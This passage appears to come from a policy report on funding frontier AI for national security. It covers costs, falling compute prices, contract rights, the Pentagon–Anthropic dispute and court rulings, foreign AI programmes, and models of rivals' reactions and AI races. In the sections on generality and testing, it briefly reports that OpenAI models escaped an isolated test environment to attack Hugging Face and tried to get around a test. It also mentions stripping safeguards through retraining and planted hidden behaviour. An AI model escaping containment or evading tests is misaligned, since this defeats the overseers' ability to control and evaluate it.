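| A vaccine stockpile | 5 years before it expires | $167 million |
| A missile force | 30 years in service | $28 million |

This comparison is a little unfair to AI. A vaccine protects people whether or not a rival has it too, and American missiles deterred the Soviet Union even though it had its own. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and still relies on it. A model also keeps working after others catch up, so the $2.5 billion is what it costs each month to be ahead, which many uses do not require.

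For some defensive work, a short lead may be enough. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations so they could prepare for cyber attacks. If a hospital uses such a model to repair a software flaw before attackers have similar tools, the repair will last long after the model has lost its lead. An intelligence agency that wants to use the same flaw for spying can do so only until someone else finds it.

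Falling costs are another reason to wait. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months. If that continued, the cost of reaching a level that takes $10 billion of computing today would be, after t months,

$10 billion × 2^(−t/8)

That is $3.5 billion after one year, $1.25 billion after two and about $440 million after three, not counting any fall in the price of computing.

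The price of using models has fallen even faster. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's index reports that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. These declines reflect better chips and more competition as well as better methods. They also apply to levels of performance that earlier models had already reached, so users of the newest models may still pay a great deal.

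In the earlier comparison between acting now and waiting, this makes the later price, c′, much lower than the present one, c. Waiting rarely lowers the price of bombs or vaccines as much. If the threat has a one-in-five chance of appearing, waiting a year to buy the $10 billion capability saves $9.3 billion on average, compared with $8 billion if the price stayed the same. Funding now makes sense only if the delay would cause an average loss of more than $9.3 billion.

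### Civilian products first

During the Cold War, advanced technology often reached the armed forces before anyone else. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s, compared with less than a fifth in the early 2020s. The Pentagon built the satellite navigation system GPS, for example, for military use, and officials limited what the public could have by deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000.

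Companies have decided who gets the latest cyber models first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offered specialised models first to small groups they had chosen, and the government had to ask for early access.

This reversal saves the military a lot of money. If commercial customers cover the $10 billion cost of developing a model and the Pentagon spends $100 million adapting it to classified networks and military tasks, the Pentagon gets the capability for 1% of the development cost.

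But the military cannot expect exclusive use of a product that the supplier sells to everyone, and it may even get the product late. If security approval takes six months and open-weight models catch up in four, soldiers will get the approved model two months after anyone could download one as good. Faster approval might then help the armed forces more than a better model would.

The military also has less influence over how AI is designed than it had over the first microchips, when the government was the only customer. An AI company that earns very little from government will design for its other customers and can refuse terms it dislikes without losing much revenue.

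The old pattern could partly return. A company might decide that its best model was too valuable or too dangerous to sell, and use it only for its own research. The state could not then buy the most advanced model on the open market, and a contract guaranteeing access would be worth much more than it is now.

### No natural size

Planners can work out roughly how many missiles or vaccine doses they need. If one missile has a 70% chance of destroying a target, two have a 91% chance, so planners need about 400 missiles for 200 targets. A campaign to give 300 million people two doses of a vaccine needs 600 million doses and some spares. The estimates behind these numbers may be wrong, as they were in the missile gap, but critics can dispute them.

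Nobody can say how much computing a general AI programme needs. An agency that doubles its computing will find uses for all of it, and whether it has enough depends partly on what its rivals have. This makes the programme hard to finish and easy to expand. When one threat fades, the programme's supporters can point to another that the same models might help to counter.

Generality has one large advantage for pre-funding, because a general system can still help when officials prepare for the wrong threat, as they often do. Suppose there are five unrelated threats, each with a 5% chance of arriving and a possible loss of $200 billion. A general system that would prevent a tenth of each loss is worth $5 billion on average, the same as a specialised defence that would prevent half the loss from one threat. Officials who are unsure which of the five to worry about should prefer the general system.

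That assumes nobody else would provide either one. If there is a 70% chance that companies would build the general system anyway, publicly funding it adds only $1.5 billion of value. Funding the specialised defence still adds the full $5 billion, because it has no private customer.

The general system may also be dangerous. If funding it raises the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected damage is $5 billion, which cancels the whole benefit even if nobody else would have built it. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, but it is hard to assume it is zero after the attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models found a weakness in their isolated test environment. Stored bombs can also have accidents, but they can't search for weaknesses in their containment as AI models can.

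The danger is hardest to reverse when a government funds an open-weight model. Users can remove its built-in safeguards with further training. The benefits may still outweigh the harm, especially for research, but if officials later discover that the model helps people make weapons, no one can recall the copies.

### Proof of delivery

A buyer can count missiles and vaccine doses, but it can find out what an AI model does only by testing it. Vaccines also need testing, but a trial can give a clear result. In Pfizer's main Covid-19 trial, more than 43,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 who later developed Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, an efficacy of about 95%. The manufacturer then had to show only that each batch matched the vaccine that had passed the trial.

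Tests of AI are rarely so conclusive. When Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, the result was consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row.

Software is easier to test in one way, since running 3,000 simulations costs far less than launching 3,000 missiles. But choosing the right simulations is difficult, because the calculation applies only if the tests resemble real use, and an enemy will look for situations the testers left out.

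Good tests also become outdated quickly. In November 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had doctorates or were studying for them answered about 65% correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had beaten specialists with doctorates on the hardest part of the set. If a government had signed a three-year contract in 2023 and tied the final payment to this test, it would have paid for something ordinary products could already do.

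A developer can also train a model for a known test, and the model itself may try to get around the test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A government that pays for high scores therefore has to keep the questions secret and replace them often. But the supplier then can't be sure what it has to achieve, and will charge more to cover the risk.

A model can gain new abilities after it passes a test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply improve an existing model through further training or better prompts and software tools. This helps the buyer, but it also means that a model that seemed harmless on delivery may become dangerous without any change to the original product. Suppliers also update their models, so the version an agency uses in June may differ from the one it approved in March. The agency can avoid that problem by keeping the approved version, but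 it then falls further behind the frontier.

### What keeps its value

These objections apply much less to the physical and human resources that frontier AI depends on. Chips are the clearest case. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's model 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer. Liang had a reason to blame his suppliers for any disappointing results, but he was also admitting a serious weakness to potential investors.

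Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it at scale. If two states run the same model, the one with ten times as many chips can search ten times as much code for flaws or operate ten times as many agents. But developers can sometimes get around a shortage of chips at home. Kratsios said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

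A $10 billion stock of chips that lasts five years costs $167 million a month, the same as the vaccine stockpile. Buildings and power connections last for decades and can serve several generations of chips. The government does not have to leave its reserve computing power idle. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and receive access to government business in peacetime. The Pentagon called on them during the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. A similar agreement could let companies use reserved data centres in ordinary years, provided some of the sites already met the standards for secret work.

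Secret data can stay useful for longer than many models. A navy's recordings of foreign submarines or an agency's records of past intrusions can help to train each new model, and no company can buy them. Preparing old archives is slow work, but an agency can do it before it knows which model it will use. But data is as easy to copy as model weights. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel and background records on more than 21 million people. Collecting an agency's best material in one place for training would create another attractive target.

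Trained staff are scarce too, and governments struggle to keep them when companies pay far more. An agency also cannot stockpile expertise in a field that changes every few months. Reservists who spend most of the year at AI companies would stay up to date. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in a new unit, Detachment 201. But four executives cannot run a data centre in a crisis, and some of their companies sell to the government, which creates a conflict of interest. A few hundred engineers would be more useful, especially if the Army obtained their security clearances in advance, because vetting can take months.

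## Who decides how a funded model may be used

Paying for an AI model does not necessarily give a government control over it. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over two uses that the company's terms prohibited, although the Pentagon said it wanted neither. Who wins such a dispute depends on what the government bought and on who can run and change the model.

### What the money buys

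The simplest purchase is access to a service. The supplier runs the model and can change it or cut the customer off. A government can also license a copy to run on its own secure network, pay for a version trained for its work, or buy the weights outright. Separately, it can obtain rights in the data and code that a contractor produces during the work.

| What the government has | If the supplier objects to a use | If the supplier fails or withdraws |
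|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | The supplier can block the use | The service stops |
| A licensed copy | The supplier can sue or end the licence, but may be unable to stop the use | The copy still works, without updates |
| Rights in data and code made under the contract | The supplier has no say over material the government may use freely | A new supplier can continue the work, but needs a model |
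| A specially trained version | The licence decides, and the training may have added or removed refusals | The copy still works, but others may struggle to retrain it |
| Ownership of the weights | The supplier has no say | The government can run and retrain the model if it has the staff and chips |

Under the Pentagon's usual rules, the government's rights to software developed for the military depend largely on who paid for the development. If public money covered all of it, the government can use, change and share the software freely. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights. For ordinary commercial software, the government generally accepts the company's standard licence.

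Private investors paid for the leading models, so the small sums the Pentagon committed in 2025 gave it no obvious claim to the weights.

The Pentagon knew about this problem and published a guide to negotiating rights in AI systems in August 2025. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope explains that the military needs to retrain and upgrade its systems, sometimes without the original developer. He argues that the Pentagon undermined its own strategy by threatening Anthropic a few months after publishing the guide.

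The terms can also depend on which company sells the model. In 2023 OpenAI prohibited military use, but the Pentagon could access its models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and had different policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

### Why weapons makers rarely had a say

A missile maker knows what it is selling and can decline the contract if it objects, but it has no part in choosing targets after delivery. Most weapons makers also depend on government orders and have no standard terms written for millions of civilian customers. An AI developer, by contrast, sells the same model for everything from tax forms to intelligence analysis, and trains it in advance to refuse some requests.

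Limits on use are common in arms exports. The United States restricts what foreign buyers may do with American weapons, so the Pentagon is more used to setting such limits than to accepting them.

The US military's disputes with weapons makers were mostly about repairs and upgrades. In 2006 the GAO found that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to change their maintenance plans for several systems, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport. The services therefore depended on the original manufacturers, but those companies did not claim a say over where the aircraft flew.

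Project Maven, in which Google used AI to identify objects in drone footage, was closer to the present problem. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the work. The company declined, but later chose not to seek a follow-on contract. Trope points out that federal procurement rules usually require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, so the Pentagon had time to find a replacement. The 2025 AI awards fall outside most of those rules, so the two sides had to negotiate any duty to keep working.

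### How the Anthropic dispute developed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side contested the main facts. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work, in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

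These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

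Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but refused to give a supplier a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first assumed that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

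Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. He signed a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

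The Pentagon continued to negotiate after the announcement and told Anthropic that they were "very close". It also kept using Claude. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

### Each side's case

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the necessary limits, and officials answerable to the President should make the remaining choices.

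At a hearing in July, government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them adequately, according to Fortune (2026). A buyer that cannot inspect a product has to trust the supplier, and the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

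Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals reflected how Claude behaved, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and did not question the military's expertise. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

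Allowing "all lawful uses" did not settle the question of surveillance. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers. Using AI to analyse enough of it may amount to mass surveillance that no law prohibits. Anthropic's limit therefore covered such surveillance, which Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance did not.

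The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot stop to negotiate with a software company during an operation. But Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The closest example in the court record involves a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon had good reason to want clearer terms in its next contract, but little evidence that Claude Gov had failed to meet its needs.

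Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two that remained in Lin's account of the negotiations. Michael may have been referring to the company's earlier or standard terms.

### Two laws and two rulings

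The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, and on 27 August she struck it down. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without first giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to end its purchases, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises.

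The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

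On 25 September, a US federal court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

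The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

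Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to all of them, not only Anthropic. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this requirement protects suppliers only if judges examine the findings closely.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their concern that developers will avoid adding safeguards if a safeguard the Pentagon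 dislikes can lead to a ban. They also noted that the Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber security.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case despite the government's opposition. His reason is that since 2018 it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings by smaller panels. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided, and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

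A final victory would let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, but would not give it a version of Claude without the limits.

### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached its classified-network agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline and amended it within days. The new wording states that the military will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another sentence, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, extends this restriction to deliberate monitoring with commercially bought personal data, the case Jain had described. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the National Security Agency and similar agencies would need a separate contract change to use the service, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

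On paper, then, OpenAI obtained a limit close to one of those Anthropic had lost its business over. Critics doubt that it is as firm. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". An agency that gathered Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could argue it had not meant to. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who helped found a political group partly funded by Anthropic, did not believe the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies.

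In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The companies were Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The announcement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon did not disclose the payments and that some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

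Michael told CNBC at the time that "guardrails" were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them. This suggests that the Pentagon was more flexible than its public position towards Anthropic implied. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement said it covered the company's Nemotron models and required their use to be consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law. The public does not know whether Google or SpaceX obtained any limits beyond those already in the law. Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

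The Intercept's contract records, released in September, provide only some of the missing information. OpenAI's amendments of 27 February include a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. Those companies may still have oversight terms in their classified-network contracts, which the government had not yet released.

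The records also contain the disputed request for "minimal refusal rates", in a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February that refers to a version with the same number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI and the Pentagon maintain that P00003 was a draft, and only the signed text could settle the matter. The government's lawyer withdrew his confirmation of P00003 within hours, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI.

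Government agencies can have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A military doctor may need to ask about nerve agents, and the disease centre's experience shows that an ordinary commercial model can be too cautious for government work. But if a model refuses almost nothing, only the contract and the chain of command limit its use, and outsiders can see little of either.

The supplier may not know much more about how its model is used. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know.

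### Ways to depend less on one supplier

After the dispute, Michael said the Pentagon wanted to address this problem by buying from several companies. If each of three suppliers has a one-in-ten chance of being unavailable in a crisis, and their problems are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in 1,000. Adding a one-in-20 chance of something that would stop all three, such as a shared cloud failure, raises the risk to about one in 20.

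Keeping several models ready also costs money. If adapting one model to classified networks costs $100 million, adapting three would cost $300 million, and staff have to test each one separately. The Pentagon may still lose capability when it switches, because the replacement may be worse at the task or need different instructions. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests how long a change can take.

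A wider choice of suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to insist on limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If Congress wants to restrict AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, it would do better to write the limits into law, which would bind the military whichever model it used.

With an open-weight model, a supplier can't cut off access. The Pentagon can keep a copy and retrain it, and a developer that later objects can do little beyond suing over the licence. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. That lag would make little difference for many tasks, though it might matter a great deal to a cyber defence team.

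Security is a more serious drawback. An enemy can download the same weights and search for instructions that make the model misbehave, although retraining may remove some of these weaknesses. The Pentagon would also have to check for hidden behaviour planted by the developer or by someone who tampered with the training data. Heidy Khlaaf argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DoD forges ahead* that commercial models in general are much less safe and secure than models built for military purposes. If the government runs an open-weight model, it is clearly responsible for how the model behaves, but it needs engineers able to take on that responsibility.

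A government would have the most control over how a model is used if it owned the weights. But building a frontier model from scratch would cost tens of billions of dollars, and newer models would soon surpass it. Buying an existing model outright could also be very expensive. If a developer expected to earn $20 billion from a model, it would want at least that much to give up selling it.

A permanent licence to a copy should cost far less, because the developer could still sell the model to everyone else. Suppose the Pentagon would otherwise pay $100 million a year for two years of service, and the extra copy adds a 1% chance of a theft that would cost the developer $10 billion. The developer would give up $200 million in fees and take on an expected loss of $100 million, so it could accept a price a little above $300 million.

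The Pentagon may not need a permanent licence. It could pay for the right to run the last approved version of a model on government machines for a year after the supplier withdraws or fails. That is about twice as long as it gave itself to remove Claude. The weights would have to be on those machines beforehand, since a company in a dispute or bankruptcy might not deliver them.

Such a right would protect the military against losing a model suddenly, but the two sides would still have to agree which limits continued to apply during that year. If the government owned the weights, the supplier would have no limits to enforce. Congress would then have to require records of how the military used the model and give inspectors with security clearances the power to read them.

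## What other governments fund, and how rivals react

Foreign governments would not see those records, so they have to judge American AI programmes from budgets, speeches and satellite pictures of building sites. Many of them also fund AI. If American spending frightens a rival into building something more dangerous, both countries can end up worse off.

### China's funds and subsidies

China's government pays for AI through several overlapping funds, so adding up their published sizes would greatly overstate the spending.

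A government guidance fund gets part of its capital from a ministry or local government, invites banks, state companies and private investors to add the rest, and hires a manager to buy shares in companies. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 of these funds in early 2020. Their combined target was 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43%. The $184 billion that Stanford HAI reports for AI companies is a better guide because it counts money the funds actually invested. Over the 24 years it covers, it averages less than $8 billion a year.

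| Instrument | Announced size | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Shareholders pay in over several years |
| National AI industry fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Nearly all of it comes from the chip fund |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | About 100 billion yuan from the central government; the rest is a hope |
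| Bank of China's AI plan (2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Mostly loans and other commercial finance |

The chip fund has the clearest security purpose. China started it in 2014 to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and added the third and largest phase less than two years after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. The six big state banks promised about a third of that phase's capital, to be paid within ten years. The fund helped build up SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, but in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed its money.

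Most of the other support looks more like growth policy. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that several Chinese cities were giving young companies vouchers for computing time, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. In 2025 it reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. That subsidy serves both aims by keeping AI companies competitive and giving domestic chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose.

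Local governments have also bought shares in at least one leading model developer. In early 2025 state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. But DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese model developer, owed little of its early success to guidance funds, because its money came from the hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already ran.

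Public investment may still attract private money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) found that Chinese government funds tended to back firms with weaker records, in more scattered places, than private funds did. Private investors often put money into the same firms afterward. Officials could have spotted overlooked companies, or investors could simply like owning shares in government-backed firms.

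Bank of America estimated in 2025 that government programmes would provide about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of China's capital spending on AI that year, more than half the total. If that is right, the Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's AI spending than the American government does. The Chinese government's spending would still be less than a tenth of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026, although the definitions and years differ.

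China is already close to the frontier, as Kimi K3 showed, but it is unclear whether it can stay there or move ahead. More money will not solve the problem Liang described to his investors, because Huawei cannot yet make enough chips at any price. The chip fund addresses that shortage directly, but building a chip factory and learning to run it well takes years.

### Five smaller programmes

The other governments with large AI programmes mostly want growth and some independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

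| Government | Main public commitment | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for computing by 2030 | Research and growth |
| European Union | €20 billion fund for up to five large AI data centres, with private partners | Growth and technological independence |
| France | About €300 million a year for a defence AI agency | Military use |
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, proposed in the 2026 budget | Growth and technological independence |
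| United Arab Emirates | State-linked investment in a campus planned to use 5 gigawatts | A new industry to replace oil income |

The British computer Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would need almost six years to repeat the largest training run anyone had carried out by July 2025. Britain therefore has no publicly funded way to train a frontier model. It has spent far less money on AISI, whose tests of Mythos Preview gave other governments information they could not easily have obtained themselves. AISI also has the most explicit security purpose of any part of the British programme.

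The EU's planned data centres, which the European Commission calls gigafactories, would each have around 100,000 advanced chips. One of them could repeat that 2025 run in about four months even with chips no faster than Isambard's. But the largest runs have been growing fourfold each year, so a gigafactory that opens in 2028 would fall well short of what the largest runs need by then. The Commission hopes to "mobilise" €200 billion for its InvestAI plan, but three-quarters of that would come from private investors.

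France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, nearly all of it private and much of it foreign. Its public money achieves more in defence. The armed forces ministry set up its own AI agency in 2024, bought a classified supercomputer and later signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer in which the state investment bank Bpifrance holds shares. Anyone can download many of Mistral's models, so France can run capable French models on secret networks without a foreign company's permission. This avoids much of the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic, though a military that needs the best model in the world would still need another supplier.

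In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build national AI models and gave them chips, data and help with hiring. Judges eliminate teams at intervals, and the remaining teams are supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Like DARPA's milestones, this design lets the state stop funding the weakest approaches. By setting this target, Korea accepts that its models will trail the frontier, but such models are good enough for most public services.

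The Emirates could have frontier computing on its territory sooner than any of the others. G42, a company linked to the ruling family, is building the first gigawatt of its Abu Dhabi campus for OpenAI. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has also bought shares in leading American developers. But OpenAI keeps its model weights, and the chips need American export licences, so Washington could withhold the next delivery. The Emirates has therefore bought a share of the profits and some influence more than an independent capability.

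### When defence looks like a threat

None of these five programmes is likely to alarm Washington or Beijing much, but the two largest powers do alarm each other. A security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, arises when a state arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress threatens no one on the other side, but a tank division might. An AI data centre is more like the tanks, because it looks the same from outside whether its models are repairing hospital software or searching a rival's power grid for weaknesses, and operators could switch between those tasks in an afternoon. Calling a $46 billion computing request the "AI Arsenal"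 gives rivals more reason to assume the purpose is offensive.

On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the aim as stopping Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. American officials could see this as defensive, because it closed a gap in existing rules. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

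Restrictions also give China more reason to pay for its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they can buy under licence, "as they try to build out their own chip stack". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he thought they were probably many years behind. But Washington did not prompt the whole Chinese effort, since China set up its chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls.

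Rivals do not always react to what the other side does. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the Soviet Union in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If China would spend the same amount whatever the United States did, the security dilemma would not be an argument against American funding.

### Adding the rival's reaction to the rule

In the original decision rule, p, the probability of the threat, was fixed. Let d be the amount by which public funding raises p, for instance because a rival responds by shortening its safety tests or preparing its own cyber weapons.

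Without public money, companies build the capability anyway with probability q, and it then prevents a share r of the loss L. The expected loss is p × (1 − q × r) × L. With public money, the capability certainly exists but the threat is more likely, so the expected loss is (p + d) × (1 − r) × L. Subtracting the second from the first, and then the cost c, gives the net benefit:

L × [p × r × (1 − q) − d × (1 − r)] − c

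The first term in the brackets is the protection the money adds. The second is the extra danger that the new capability does not remove.

With p at 0.2, r at 0.5 and q at 0.7, the first term is 0.03 and the second is half of d. If d is 0.06, the two terms cancel out, and the government spends c without preventing any loss on average, however large L is. This d is a rise in the probability of the threat from 20% to 26%, which is too small for any intelligence agency to detect reliably.

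The table shows the rise that cancels the gain for other values of r and q, with p still at 0.2.

| Share of the loss prevented (r) | Rise that cancels the gain if q = 0 | If q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 percentage points | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 80 points | 24 points |

Funding a very effective defence can therefore still help even if rivals react strongly. In the bottom row with q at zero, funding breaks even before costs even if it makes the threat certain, because the defence stops four-fifths of the damage. If the defence is weak and companies were probably going to build it anyway, even a small reaction can cancel the benefit of funding it.

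Funding can also deter a rival from attacking, which makes d negative. With the $46 billion request, a possible loss of $1 trillion and a q of 0.7, the spending loses $16 billion on average if the rival does not react. If the spending lowers the probability of an attack by five percentage points, it gains $9 billion on average. If it raises the probability by three points, it loses $31 billion. A difference of a few percentage points in d can therefore change whether the funding is worthwhile, and both sides of the argument are guessing at its value.

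The rule may overstate the effect of public money. Chinese planners can also see the $725 billion of private capital spending, and may reasonably assume that the Pentagon will have access to whatever it produces, so an extra $46 billion might not alarm them much. Their reaction depends on what they can see the money buying, since a military training centre is more worrying than another commercial data centre.

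### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this kind of reaction mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. That team's level of care is also the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

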